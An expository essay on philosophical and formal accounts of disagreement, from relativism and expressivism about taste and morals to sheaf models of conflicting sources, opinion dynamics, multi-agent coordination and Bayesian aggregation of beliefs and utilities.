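MacFarlane's own view, relativism, keeps a single claim for the friends to disagree about. The claim that the chili is tasty has a truth value only relative to a taste, and the taste that matters belongs to whoever is judging the claim, who may not be the person who made it. In his terms, an assertion of $p$ made in context $c_1$ is accurate, as judged from context $c_2$, if $p$ is true given the facts in $c_1$ and the taste of the judge in $c_2$. For Ruth and Omar this gives:

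| | By Ruth's taste | By Omar's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: "It is tasty" | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| Omar: "It is not tasty" | Inaccurate | Accurate |

Each column contains only one accurate assertion, so the friends disagree in the sense that nobody, whatever their taste, can judge both assertions to be accurate. But neither friend has broken MacFarlane's rule for assertion, because it requires only that each friend's assertion be accurate by their own taste, and both are.

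On a related view, which MacFarlane calls nonindexical contextualism, there is also one claim that Ruth accepts and Omar rejects, but the speaker's taste determines whether an assertion is accurate, no matter who assesses it. Both friends are then accurate. This view and relativism differ over whether people should retract old remarks when their tastes change. On nonindexical contextualism, the boy who praised fish sticks was accurate, so he has nothing to take back as an adult who dislikes them. On relativism, he should withdraw the remark, and MacFarlane thinks people in this position do feel pressure to do so. The evidence for this is not very strong, since many adults would say "I used to like them" and leave the old remark alone.

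*Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) raises a different objection. When two people disagree, rationality sometimes requires at least one of them to revise a belief, as it may in the case of the restaurant bill. A faultless disagreement of the relativist's kind never requires this, which is a reason to doubt that it is a disagreement at all. MacFarlane suggests that such arguments serve another purpose. If people said only "this tastes good to me", there would be much less controversy, but also less pressure on people to bring their tastes together. He thinks people find controversy uncomfortable, and that using words like "delicious" and "funny" draws on this discomfort to create that pressure. That may explain why people argue about chili, but it does not answer the objection that these arguments never require anyone to revise a belief. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and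 Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, argues that neither relativism nor its rival expressivism solves the problem as promised.

### Values as plans

Expressivists think that when Ruth calls the chili tasty, she is expressing her liking for it, as she could by licking her lips, rather than describing the chili or herself. This view makes it hard to explain how one liking can contradict another. On A. J. Ayer's early version, likings cannot contradict each other, and Ayer accepted that people never really dispute questions of value.

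Allan Gibbard's *Thinking How to Live* (2003) treats judgments about what to do as plans. To judge that something is the thing to do in a situation is to plan to do it in that situation, even if one will never face it. Plans must be consistent with each other in a way that likings need not be. A person with room for only one dessert can still like two, but cannot sensibly plan to eat both and also plan to eat only one.

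Gibbard represents the content of such a judgment with pairs, each made up of a way the world might be and a complete plan for what to do. Suppose the chili may be hot or mild, and consider two plans. The claim "the chili is the thing to eat" then holds at three of the four pairs:

| | Plan: eat whatever is served | Plan: refuse hot food |
|---|---|---|
| The chili is hot | Holds | Fails |
| The chili is mild | Holds | Holds |

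Ruth and Omar both believe that the chili is hot, but she plans to eat whatever is served and he plans to refuse hot food. She accepts the claim that the chili is tasty, and he rejects it. If Omar came to believe that the chili was mild, he would accept the claim too, without changing his plan. Judgments rule out pairs of factual possibilities and plans, just as a barometer reading rules out possibilities about the weather, so ordinary logic applies to claims that mix fact and value.

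However, the circumstances a plan covers include the planner's own tastes. Ruth will probably plan to leave the chili alone in the case where she has Omar's palate, and Omar will probably plan to eat it in the case where he has hers, so their plans for the same circumstances match. Gibbard's account therefore seems to suit "ought" better than "tasty", though MacFarlane describes how one might extend it to "tasty" with a formal semantics much like his own.

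### Three tests and four pairs

These accounts suggest three formal tests of whether two people, A and B, disagree.

- **Truth.** Let $T_A$ be the set of possibilities in which what A believes is true, and define $T_B$ in the same way. A and B disagree if no possibility is in both sets: $T_A \cap T_B = \varnothing$.
- **Satisfaction.** Let $S_A$ be the set of possibilities in which A gets what A wants. A and B disagree if $S_A \cap S_B = \varnothing$.
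- **Coherence.** A and B disagree if one person could not coherently hold both of their attitudes.

Worsnip proposes the coherence test in *Disagreement as Interpersonal Incoherence* (2019) as a definition of disagreement in a wide sense that covers beliefs, credences, attitudes and decisions about what to do. Under a similar test from MacFarlane, you disagree with an attitude if you could not coherently adopt it without changing your mind.

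The truth test requires contents to include the time, because "Joe is sitting", said at two o'clock, is compatible with "Joe is not sitting", said at three. If someone holds a belief that cannot be true, such as that 7 × 8 = 54, the set $T_A$ is empty, and the test wrongly implies that this person disagrees with everybody about everything. MacFarlane instead requires that the accuracy of one belief preclude the accuracy of the other, but he leaves "preclude" undefined because he finds counterexamples to the obvious definitions.

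Here are four pairs of people. Ruth and Omar differ over whether the chili is tasty. Two children, Ann and Ben, each want the last slice of pizza. Two neighbours each want to live in their own home town, one in Dayton and the other in Toledo. Two forecasters have credences of 0.6 and 0.9 in the same claim.

The result of the coherence test depends on how one describes a desire. If Ann and Ben both want *to eat the slice*, they agree by this test, because one person can have that desire. But one can also say that Ann wants *Ann to eat the slice* and Ben wants *Ben to eat the slice*, and nobody could coherently aim at both. MacFarlane makes this point with two people and a cupcake, and prefers the first description, which leaves out the person's name. The table gives both versions, treating one friend as wanting to eat the chili and the other as wanting to avoid it.

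| Pair | Truth | Satisfaction | Coherence, no names | Coherence, with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chili | Depends on what "tasty" means | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Last slice | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Home towns | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Credences of 0.6 and 0.9 | Agree | Does not apply | Disagree | Disagree |

The forecasters pass the truth test because they have credences in the same claim, which is compatible with itself. They fail the coherence test because one person with both credences would pay 90 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the claim is true and sell the same ticket for 60, losing 30 dollars whether or not the claim is true. The binary definition of disagreement also misses this case because both credences are above 0.5.

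### Whether one definition fits all four

Most people would probably say that the friends, the children and the forecasters disagree in some sense, and that the neighbours do not, since each can live happily at home. No column of the table matches all of these judgments. Under the coherence test without names, the children do not disagree and the neighbours do. Adding names corrects both of those results, but the friends no longer count as disagreeing about the chili, because one person could coherently want Ruth to eat it and Omar to avoid it.

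Combining the tests does not help much. If people disagree whenever they fail either the satisfaction test or the coherence test without names, all four pairs disagree, including the neighbours. MacFarlane gives a more striking example of the same fault. Jane prefers Bob's company to everyone else's, and Bob prefers hers. Neither could adopt the other's preference and keep their own, so they count as disagreeing even though they get on very well.

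The chili case may differ from the home town case because of what the people say. The neighbours report where they would like to live, while Ruth and Omar make opposite claims about the chili itself. If one neighbour said that Dayton was a better town and the other denied it, they would seem to disagree just as Ruth and Omar do. Ruth and Omar would seem much more like the neighbours if they said only "I like it" and "I don't". Whether they disagree about the chili therefore depends on the truth test, whose result varies with the account of "tasty" one accepts.

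Coherence is also hard to define. Worsnip proposes in *What is (In)coherence?* that attitudes are incoherent if, by their nature, anyone who has them all is disposed to give up at least one when fully aware of them. Fink objects in *What (in)coherence is not* that this definition does not cover every combination of attitudes and can count a person as incoherent for having a single attitude.

Some philosophers would say that only one of the four pairs disagrees in the strict sense. They hold that all disagreement is disagreement in belief, and that people whose tastes or credences clash disagree only in a derivative sense. Shemmer and Bex-Priestley describe this position in *Disagreement without belief* (2021). *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* (2023) objects that the position's defenders have given no arguments for it.

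In *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer propose that people disagree if their diverging attitudes imply, given some project they share, that at least one of them has reason to change their mind. On this definition, the neighbours disagree only once they decide to buy a house together, and the friends disagree if they have to cook one dish for both of them. How to combine the friends' utilities into a single decision is a further problem, which arises again with the two duellists. The definition fits ordinary judgments about the four pairs better than the formal tests do, but to apply it a modeller would need to know the people's credences and utilities, what they are trying to do together, and what counts as a reason to change. It is less clear how the definition applies to the Greeks and the Indians, who may not have shared any project before they had heard of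 each other.

### A moral dispute

In Stevenson's main example of a moral dispute, a union says that a company ought to raise wages, and the company says that it ought not to. They may disagree in belief about the cost of living or the company's profits. But Stevenson thinks the disagreement in attitude determines which beliefs matter. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. And if the company comes to favor higher wages, the argument ends, even if they still disagree about the cost of living.

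The union and the company fail the satisfaction test, because wages cannot both rise and stay the same. They also fail the coherence test, with or without names, since both attitudes concern what the same company does. Unlike Ruth and Omar, they cannot settle the matter by each having what they like. The result is less clear if the company says only that it is *permitted* to keep wages where they are. A rise in wages does not frustrate an attitude of permission, so expressivists need a fuller account of what someone expresses by saying "that isn't wrong".

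The truth test divides realists from expressivists. Moral realists hold that there is a fact about what the company ought to pay, so the two claims cannot both be true. Realists can still allow that neither side has reasoned badly. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that realism is compatible with faultless moral disagreement in this epistemic sense. Stevenson, an early expressivist, concluded that people might agree on every scientific fact and still have opposed attitudes, in which case science could not settle their dispute. He reached a similar conclusion in a 1944 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Yale denied him tenure, apparently because of it.

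Realists can object that Ann and Ben also want incompatible things, yet neither thinks the other is mistaken about anything, so conflicting attitudes don't seem to be enough for a moral disagreement. Modern expressivists can reply that their theories let people reason with moral judgments much as they do with beliefs. Kölbel points out that these expressivists will also accept that it is a mistake to judge that something is the case when it is not. An expressivist who supports the union will therefore say that the company is mistaken, as a realist would, and both will deny that the dispute is faultless. They disagree about what the mistake consists in, and the three tests cannot settle that.

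Expressivists have also used disagreement to argue for their view. In 1952 the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary among islanders who praise people for collecting scalps. The missionary calls the meek "good" and the islanders call the scalp collectors "good". If the word described whatever each group applied it to, they would not be disagreeing. But they plainly do disagree, so Hare concluded that "good" means the same to both and that its meaning lies in commending. Plunkett and Sundell retell the case while rejecting its stereotypes.

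Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a similar argument against realists who think that "good" refers to whatever natural property causes people to use the word. They imagined a second Earth where a different property causes people to use it. On that theory, people from the two planets would mean different things by "good" and could not disagree about what is good, though it seems that they could. Plunkett and Sundell reply to both arguments that people who mean different things by "good" may still disagree about how to use the word. If so, the disagreement between the missionary and the islanders does not show what "good" means.

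## Three medical guidelines that match in pairs but not all together

The tests applied to the chili compare two people at a time. With three or more sources, comparing pairs may not be enough, because every pair can match while no single account fits them all. Abramsky and Carù (2019), in *Non-locality, contextuality and valuation algebras*, give an example with three guidelines on breast cancer screening. They adapted it from a real conflict in Zadrozny and Garbayo (2018), *A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements. Preliminary Report and Discussion*, but altered the details, so it is not medical advice. The original recommendations, for women aged 50 to 74, came from a table by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One organization recommended a mammogram every year and another recommended one every two years, so the two plainly contradicted each other. The conflict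 in Abramsky and Carù's version is harder to spot because each pair of guidelines matches.

Each guideline covers two of three things: the woman's age, the type of exam, and how often she has it. In a clinical exam, a doctor or nurse examines the breasts by hand.

| Guideline 1: exam | Guideline 1: how often |
|---|---|
| Mammogram | Every year |
| Clinical exam | Every year |
| Clinical exam | Every two years |

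| Guideline 2: age | Guideline 2: exam |
|---|---|
| 50 to 54 | Mammogram |
| 55 and over | Clinical exam |

| Guideline 3: age | Guideline 3: how often |
|---|---|
| 50 to 54 | Every year |
| 55 and over | Every two years |

Each pair of guidelines matches on the column it shares. Guidelines 1 and 2 both list mammograms and clinical exams in the exam column. Guidelines 1 and 3 both list "every year" and "every two years" in the frequency column. Guidelines 2 and 3 have the same two age groups.

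To join the three tables, we keep every combination of age, exam and frequency that all of them allow. Only two remain:

| Age | Exam | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 54 | Mammogram | Every year |
| 55 and over | Clinical exam | Every two years |

If we now delete the age column, we recover only two of guideline 1's three rows. The missing row is the yearly clinical exam, because guideline 2 gives clinical exams only to women aged 55 and over, and guideline 3 gives those women an exam only every two years.

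### Local and global agreement

Sources agree locally if any two of them match where they overlap. They agree globally if one overall account reproduces every source exactly. Let $R_i$ be the table from source $i$ and $S_i$ its set of columns, and write $R[S]$ for what is left of a table $R$ after we delete the columns outside $S$ and any repeated rows. Local agreement means that for every pair of sources

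$$R_i[S_i \cap S_j] = R_j[S_i \cap S_j]$$

Global agreement means that there is a single table $G$, covering all the columns, such that for every source

$$G[S_i] = R_i$$

Global agreement implies local agreement, since two tables taken from the same $G$ must match where they overlap. The converse can fail, as it does for the three guidelines, which match in pairs but not all together.

Abramsky and Carù prove that for tables like these, if any overall table $G$ reproduces all the sources, the join does too. It is therefore enough to test the join. Each row of such a $G$ fits every source, so the join contains that row. This means the join reproduces everything in each source, and it adds nothing because all its rows fit every source.

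The guidelines can fail in this way because their columns overlap in a cycle. Guidelines 1 and 2 share exam, 2 and 3 share age, and 3 and 1 share frequency. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, prove that agreement in pairs guarantees global agreement exactly when the pattern of overlaps has no cycle. Their theorem combines a 1962 result about probabilities with a 1983 result about databases. If guideline 3 had covered age and cost, the three would have formed a chain, and matching in pairs would have been enough. A cycle doesn't guarantee global disagreement, though. All three guidelines would agree globally if guideline 1 stopped offering the yearly clinical exam. Atserias and Kolaitis compare agreement in pairs without global agreement to M. C. Escher's *Waterfall*, in which each part looks possible but the water runs downhill from the foot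 of the waterfall to its top.

### Whether a patient can follow all three

Abramsky and Carù conclude that it is impossible to follow all the guidelines at once, but this is true only of a woman who chooses the yearly clinical exam. A woman of 52 who has a mammogram every year complies with all three guidelines, and so does a woman of 60 who has a clinical exam every two years. The guidelines disagree under the definition only because Guideline 1 is more permissive than the other two together. Two guidelines can disagree for the same reason. One that allows a mammogram every one or two years does not agree, even locally, with one that requires it every two years, though a patient could follow both.

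Whether this is a fault depends on what the rows mean. If the tables were three clerks' summaries of what a clinic's patients had done, the first would imply that somebody had a clinical exam every year and the other two that nobody did, so at least one clerk would have made a mistake. The definition suits such records. For advice, where a row may merely permit something, it seems more useful to ask whether the join has any rows left.

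Zadrozny and Garbayo ask roughly that question, but they use the word "disagree" differently. They say that sources merely disagree if some choice satisfies all of them, and are contradictory if no choice does. In their example of mere disagreement, one organization recommends at least 150 minutes of exercise a week, another 150 to 300 minutes a week, and a third at least 30 minutes a day. Someone who exercises for 30 minutes every day does 210 minutes a week and satisfies all three.

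Their method can also show where guidelines conflict. A third organization in the real screening table recommended mammograms every year up to 54, and every one or two years after that. Its advice is compatible with the yearly guideline at every age, but with the two-yearly guideline only from 55. Zadrozny and Garbayo admit that the mathematics is heavy for such a result, and that they do not know whether their method would improve on a Bayesian approach.

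Abramsky and Carù call the case in which the join is empty "complete disagreement". For example, let $A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for whether Anna, Boris and Clara came to a party. One witness says that Anna and Boris either both came or both stayed away, so $A = B$. A second says the same of Boris and Clara, so $B = C$. A third says that exactly one of Clara and Anna came, so $C \neq A$. Any two witnesses mention one guest in common, and both leave open whether that guest came, so they agree locally. But the first two statements together imply that $A = C$, which contradicts the third. No guest list fits all three statements, whereas the guidelines left two rows that a patient could follow.

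Coloring a map can fail in the same way. Malawi, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zambia all border one another. Three colors are enough to give any two of them different colors, but not enough to give all four different colors.

### Sheaves and quantum physics

A sheaf is a mathematical structure that attaches data to views and gives rules for comparing the data where the views overlap. In the screening example, each view is a set of columns, and the rule is to delete the columns that two views do not share. A rule can also convert data, for example by multiplying minutes of exercise per day by seven to compare them with minutes per week.

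If each guideline had a single row of definite values, and the rows matched in pairs, they would combine into one full description of a patient. Sources can match in pairs but not all together only when they leave alternatives open or give probabilities.

Sources that match in pairs but not all together occur in quantum physics. In some experiments, researchers can measure only certain combinations of quantities together, and each combination has its own table of probabilities. The results are contextual if these tables match wherever they overlap but no single set of probabilities for all the quantities reproduces every table. Abramsky and Carù prove that if the tables match on their overlaps, the results are contextual exactly when the tables, treated as sources of information, disagree globally. They also prove that complete disagreement corresponds to the strongest form of contextuality.

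A standard case, due to the physicist John Bell, shows how probabilities can produce such a disagreement. One experimenter measures either $a_1$ or $a_2$, and another measures either $b_1$ or $b_2$. Every result is 0 or 1. For one experiment, quantum theory predicts these figures:

| Measured together | Chance that the two results are equal |
|---|---|
| $a_1$ and $b_1$ | 100% |
| $a_1$ and $b_2$ | 75% |
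| $a_2$ and $b_1$ | 75% |
| $a_2$ and $b_2$ | 25% |

Taken alone, each result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other experimenter measures, so the tables agree locally. Suppose one set of probabilities covered all four results. If the two results matched in each of the first three pairs, then $a_2 = b_1 = a_1 = b_2$. So $a_2$ and $b_2$ can differ only when at least one of those pairs differs, and the chance of that is at most 0 + 25% + 25% = 50%. But in the table they differ 75% of the time, so no such set of probabilities exists.

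The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful because methods from one field can be applied in another, though it does not mean that medical guidelines behave like particles. Abramsky and Carù report that algorithms for combining information, when adapted to physics, have greatly outperformed earlier ways of detecting some kinds of contextuality.

### Private opinions and public agreement

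A guideline is the same for every reader, but people may say different things to different listeners. Hansen and Ghrist (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves*, built a model of this. Each person has private opinions, written as numbers that are positive for approval and negative for disapproval. For each neighbour, the person also has a rule that turns these opinions into a public statement. Let $x_u$ be person $u$'s private opinions and $F_{u,e}$ the rule that $u$ uses in conversation $e$. Public disagreement is the sum, over all conversations, of the squared difference between the two statements:

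$$D = \sum_{e=(u,v)} \left\| F_{u,e}\,x_u - F_{v,e}\,x_v \right\|^2$$

Suppose Ruth's opinion of a politician is +1 and Omar's is −1. If both are honest, $D$ is $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$. If Omar instead reports the opposite of what he thinks, his rule multiplies his opinion by −1, so his statement is +1 and $D$ is zero, although their private opinions have not changed. Hansen and Ghrist give a similar example with four people, two who like a politician and two who do not. The second pair are honest with each other but tell their other neighbours a polite lie, so nobody publicly disagrees.

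In the model, two people can discuss a topic without having the same concepts. In another of Hansen and Ghrist's examples, two people discuss whether to have lunch at a pub. One has private opinions about sandwiches and noise, the other about long walks and quick meals, and each uses these to form an opinion of the pub.

Public disagreement can fall in two ways. In the first, opinions change while the rules for expressing them stay fixed. Hansen and Ghrist prove that if everyone keeps adjusting their opinions in the direction that reduces $D$ fastest, the group settles at the nearest set of opinions for which $D$ is zero. When everyone is honest, this process is the same as in older models where people average their opinions with their neighbours', and Ruth and Omar both end at 0.

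The other way is for the rules to change while opinions stay fixed, which Hansen and Ghrist call "learning to lie". In their example, two people start out honest, with opinions of −4 and +1. The rules then change to the ones closest to honesty that remove the public disagreement. The first person multiplies −4 by about −0.18 and the second multiplies +1 by about 0.71, so both publicly report about 0.71. The person with the stronger opinion ends up lying because the same change in the multiplier moves that person's statement four times as far.

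*Learning to Lie with Sheaves* (O'Connor and Tenorio, 2022) simulates three people whose opinions and rules change together. Their opinions on whether category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, is "cool" start at −1, 1 and 3. The two who like it end up lying to the one who does not, and the one who started at 3 has to lie the most. The people who started at −1 and 1 almost stop talking to each other because both now multiply their opinions by numbers close to zero, which removes public disagreement as effectively as lying does.

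A low value of $D$ is therefore weak evidence that people agree. Someone who hears only the statements cannot tell an honest +1 from a −1 with its sign reversed, so fitting the model to real people would require another source for their private opinions, such as an anonymous survey. Hansen and Ghrist leave open whether people who meet opposition change their minds or only what they say.

Their model also allows for stubborn people, whose opinions never change. Suppose Ruth stays at +1, another neighbour stays at −1, and Omar talks with both. If everyone is honest, $D$ cannot reach zero, because its lowest value is 1 + 1 = 2, when Omar is at 0.

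*Selective Adaptation of Beliefs and Communication on Cellular Sheaves* (Bosca and Ghrist, January 2026) extends this to people who are only partly stubborn. A person may refuse to change some opinions but not others, or may adapt how they speak to only some neighbours. In one example, four people talk in a ring and one of them holds a single opinion fixed. Public disagreement falls from 5 to 1 and stays there. In another, all the opinions are fixed and one person will not change how they speak. Public disagreement again falls from 5 to 1, but this time the rest remains because one of the stubborn speaker's neighbours has an opinion of zero, and no multiplier can turn zero into the 1 that the stubborn speaker expresses.

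Bosca and Ghrist also show that the outcome depends on how fast opinions change relative to the rules for expressing them. If people adapt their speech much faster than their beliefs, they can agree in public with their beliefs almost unchanged. If their beliefs change much faster, they come to hold beliefs that fit their fixed ways of speaking.

### From a summit to working systems

In May 2021 the Topos Institute, which researches applied category theory, held an online summit for category theorists and AI safety researchers, including some from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* lists "What is disagreement?" among the category theorists' concerns.

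David Jaz Myers gave a lecture there on three ways to model the world. In the first, there is one model, and whatever it contains is real. In the second, there are many equivalent models, and whatever stays the same across them is real. In the third, the models are not equivalent, and what is real depends on how they handle disagreement, which is itself part of the overall model. Myers matched this third way with sheaves. Possible disagreements show up in the sheaf's cohomology, a calculation that can detect when local data do not fit together.

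Hirsh, who recorded the summit, thought ideas like this had not yet been much practical help. In most of the conversations he witnessed, the category theorists questioned the safety researchers' concepts, and he did not hear them go on to offer tools. When someone wanted to control AI, for example, the category theorists asked whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathized with them but found this a bit frustrating, and he suggested a second summit to test whether any of the abstractions worked.

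Engineers have since built systems that use sheaves. Seely, Cupiał and Jones (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination via Sheaf-ADMM*, divide a problem among many small programs, or agents, each of which sees only part of it. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, is a standard way to split up an optimization problem. In each round, every agent proposes a solution to its own part. The system then adjusts the proposals so that those of neighbouring agents match more closely where their parts overlap. Each agent stores the difference between its proposal and the adjusted version, which changes its next proposal. Training determines what has to match. Sakana AI, the company where Seely and Jones work, says that agents need to agree only on the boundaries where their tasks overlap.

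The system assigns 27 agents to a Sudoku puzzle, one for each row, column and box. It solved 92.6% of the test puzzles, while a more conventional network of communicating agents with about the same number of parameters solved 10.7%. In a separate comparison, the system solved 92.5% when it learned what neighbours should match on, but only 6.1% when they had to match on everything. This is good evidence that partial agreement can help agents coordinate, but little evidence about disputes, because all 27 agents are trying to complete the same puzzle. Seely and colleagues leave the study of agents with mixed or opposed incentives to future work.

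Another system models something closer to a dispute about facts. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) uses a sheaf to compare language-model agents that would help run future mobile phone networks. Each agent sees only some of the network's measurements, so the system compares two agents only on what both can measure. In the paper's example, one agent scores the network's signaling at 85 out of 100 and another scores it at 80, a gap of 5. The system ignores the first agent's score for user traffic, which that agent cannot measure.

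Removing such gaps does not make the scores correct. In the same example, the first agent announces an unsupported score of 70 for user traffic. A third agent, whose own measurements point to about 35, reads this and reports 52. Checking the third agent alone reveals no problem, because it does measure user traffic. Chergui and colleagues prove that checking agents one at a time misses exactly the statistical dependence between their messages. This dependence accounted for up to 23% of the group's total departure from what the system expected given each agent's own measurements. The comparison covers any differences in how the agents read the network, but not conflicts over what the network should do.

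## Two duellists who agree to fight for opposite reasons

Two people can agree on an action while disagreeing about both the facts and what they want. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who plan to fight a duel in which one will kill the other. Either can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to losing and 0 to not fighting, and each has a credence of 0.85 that he will win. The duel's expected utility for each is therefore 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both want to fight.

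Their credences cannot both be right. Let $p$ be the probability that the first man wins. His expected utility is $p - 5(1-p) = 6p - 5$, and the second man's is $1 - 6p$, so the two always add to −4. The first man should want to fight only if $p$ is above 5/6, and the second only if it is below 1/6, so no single probability would make both of them want to fight.

The duel is a problem for the Pareto principle, the principle that a group should prefer one option to another if everyone in the group does. Economists have long treated this as almost beyond dispute. A Pareto improvement is a change that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes, with each person judging by their own credences and utilities. Both duellists prefer fighting to not fighting, so the duel is a Pareto improvement.

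### Spurious unanimity

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but not the reasons for it. The duellists both agree to fight because their opposed beliefs and opposed preferences cancel out.

Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they think it will bring in a flood of foreign goods and techniques that will sweep away a backward way of life. The rest want it because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so the bridge will make life a little more convenient and leave their traditions alone. An international organization will pay for the bridge if the people agree. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organization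 no reason to build it, because a bare preference is not a reason for anyone else. The organization has to look at the reasons behind the preference, and it could accept both sets only by believing that the bridge will transform the country and that it will not.

It is easy to construct such cases. Let bet $a$ give outcome $c$ if an event $E$ happens and outcome $c'$ if it does not, and let bet $b$ do the reverse. Person $i$ prefers $a$ to $b$ exactly when

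$$[P_i(E) - P_i(\text{not } E)]\,[U_i(c) - U_i(c')] > 0$$

If one person thinks $E$ likely and prefers $c$, both brackets are positive, and so is their product. If the other thinks $E$ unlikely and prefers $c'$, both brackets are negative, so the product is again positive. Mongin shows that in a standard model, where one can always divide events more finely, any difference in credences produces infinitely many of these cases, provided the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

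### Groups whose members share their credences

The Pareto principle has a stronger claim when the members of a group have the same credences. In 1955 Harsanyi proved what it then implies, in a theorem that Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, restates. Suppose that every member ranks gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities, and that the group does so too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

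$$U_G = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + \dots + a_nU_n + b$$

The theorem does not determine the weights. This version allows negative weights, though stronger forms of the Pareto principle rule them out. If the duellists have equal weights and the same credence, the group values the duel at −4, whatever that credence is, and calls it off.

### Why different credences cause trouble

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin examines what happens when people differ in both credences and utilities. A group is Bayesian if it has one set of credences and one utility function, and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose two people have different credences, and neither's utility function is a rescaled or reversed version of the other's. If a Bayesian group adopts every strict preference they share, it must copy one person's credences and utilities exactly, which makes that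 person a dictator. If the group must also adopt one person's preference whenever the other is indifferent, no Bayesian group is possible, not even a dictatorship.

The reason is visible in the duel. An argument like Harsanyi's still gives a weighted sum, but now each person's expected utility uses that person's own credences. Leaving constants aside, an outcome $x$ in a state of the world $s$ therefore contributes

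$$a_1P_1(s)\,U_1(x) + a_2P_2(s)\,U_2(x)$$

to the group's total. For the group to be Bayesian, this has to equal $P_G(s)\,U_G(x)$, with the same function $U_G$ in every state. Suppose the duellists have equal weights. In the state where the first man is the better shot, his utility counts for 0.85 and his opponent's for 0.15. In the state where the second man is the better shot, these figures are reversed. The group would have to care mostly about whichever man was going to win, and no single utility function can represent that. The balance between the two men is the same in every state only if they have the same credences or if one of the weights is zero, which makes the other man a dictator.

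One could let the group's utility function vary from state to state. This is sometimes reasonable for individuals, since money is worth less to a person in states where they are dead. Mongin finds that this removes the paradox, but one can then no longer infer the group's credences from its preferences. When he adds enough assumptions to recover the credences, weaker versions of the impossibility return.

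### Respecting unanimity only when beliefs match

Gilboa and colleagues still require the group to be Bayesian, but they weaken the Pareto principle. The group must respect unanimous preferences only when the outcomes depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability, so it can reject the duel. They prove that a Bayesian group meets this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its credences are a weighted sum of the members' credences. With equal weights, the duellists' group has a credence of 0.5 in each man's victory and a utility of −2 for either result, so it prefers no duel.

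The decision theorist Howard Raiffa noticed in 1968 that every expert on a panel could prefer one option even though their average probabilities and average utilities favored another. He thought the averages were the better guide.

However, people can also agree on a probability for bad reasons. In an example from Mongin, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white and both people drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each puts the chance of an even number at 10%. They would both say this only if both had drawn white, so the observer can work out that the number is certainly even. Averaging their credences would still give 10%. *Bayesian social aggregation*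 (2024) makes a similar objection to the condition that Gilboa and colleagues proposed, since it can force a group to follow people who agree only because they have different private information.

Dietrich points out that a shared credence can also rest on opposed beliefs. Everyone might expect Brexit to harm the British economy, some because they trust the government's advisers and think they predicted harm, and others because they distrust the advisers and think they denied it. He therefore requires a group to respect unanimity only when its members agree about the probability of everything.

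### Pooling beliefs and utilities by different rules

If a group forms its credences and utilities separately, it needs a pooling rule for each. As with the diners' bill, averaging credences can give different results depending on whether people pool before or after they learn something. Dietrich shows that the order can reverse a group's decision.

In his version of the duel, the second man does not mind dying, so he assigns losing a utility of 0. There are three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon and would win with it. The first man's credences in these are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second man's are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both want to fight. The group averages their utilities, which gives 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. At the start, the group opposes the duel under either rule in the table. Then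 both men learn that neither has a better weapon. The table shows the utility the group now expects from the duel.

| Rule for credences | Pool, then learn | Learn, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | +0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric | +0.01 | +0.01 |

A group that averages credences should now want the duel if it updates its old credences by Bayes' rule, but not if it averages the men's new ones. The geometric rule gives the same answer both ways. Dietrich proves that, with the members' utilities held fixed, a group that follows Bayes' rule, meets his weak unanimity condition and never makes sudden jumps must add up utilities and pool credences geometrically. His group is more consistent than the one that averages, but it can overrule its members more often. The new information also makes his group favor the duel by a tiny margin, which is a little disconcerting.

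### Giving up the single group agent

Some decisions, such as whether a country goes to war, have to be made for everyone at once. Trades between individuals do not, so economists can ask whether a particular trade is an improvement without working out what the whole group prefers. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades:

- Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob likes a banana as much as two apples. She gives him her banana for his apple.
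- Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann has a credence of 2/3 that oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year, and Bill has a credence of 1/3. They bet their dollars on it.

The algebra is identical, and in suitable units each person's expected utility rises from 1 to 4/3. But at least one of Ann and Bill must have the wrong probability, whereas tastes cannot be wrong. So Gilboa and colleagues propose that a trade should count as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and there is some single credence under which everyone would still prefer it. The fruit trade passes this test, but the oil bet and the duel both fail. In the oil bet, Ann gains only if the probability is above one half and Bill only if it is below.

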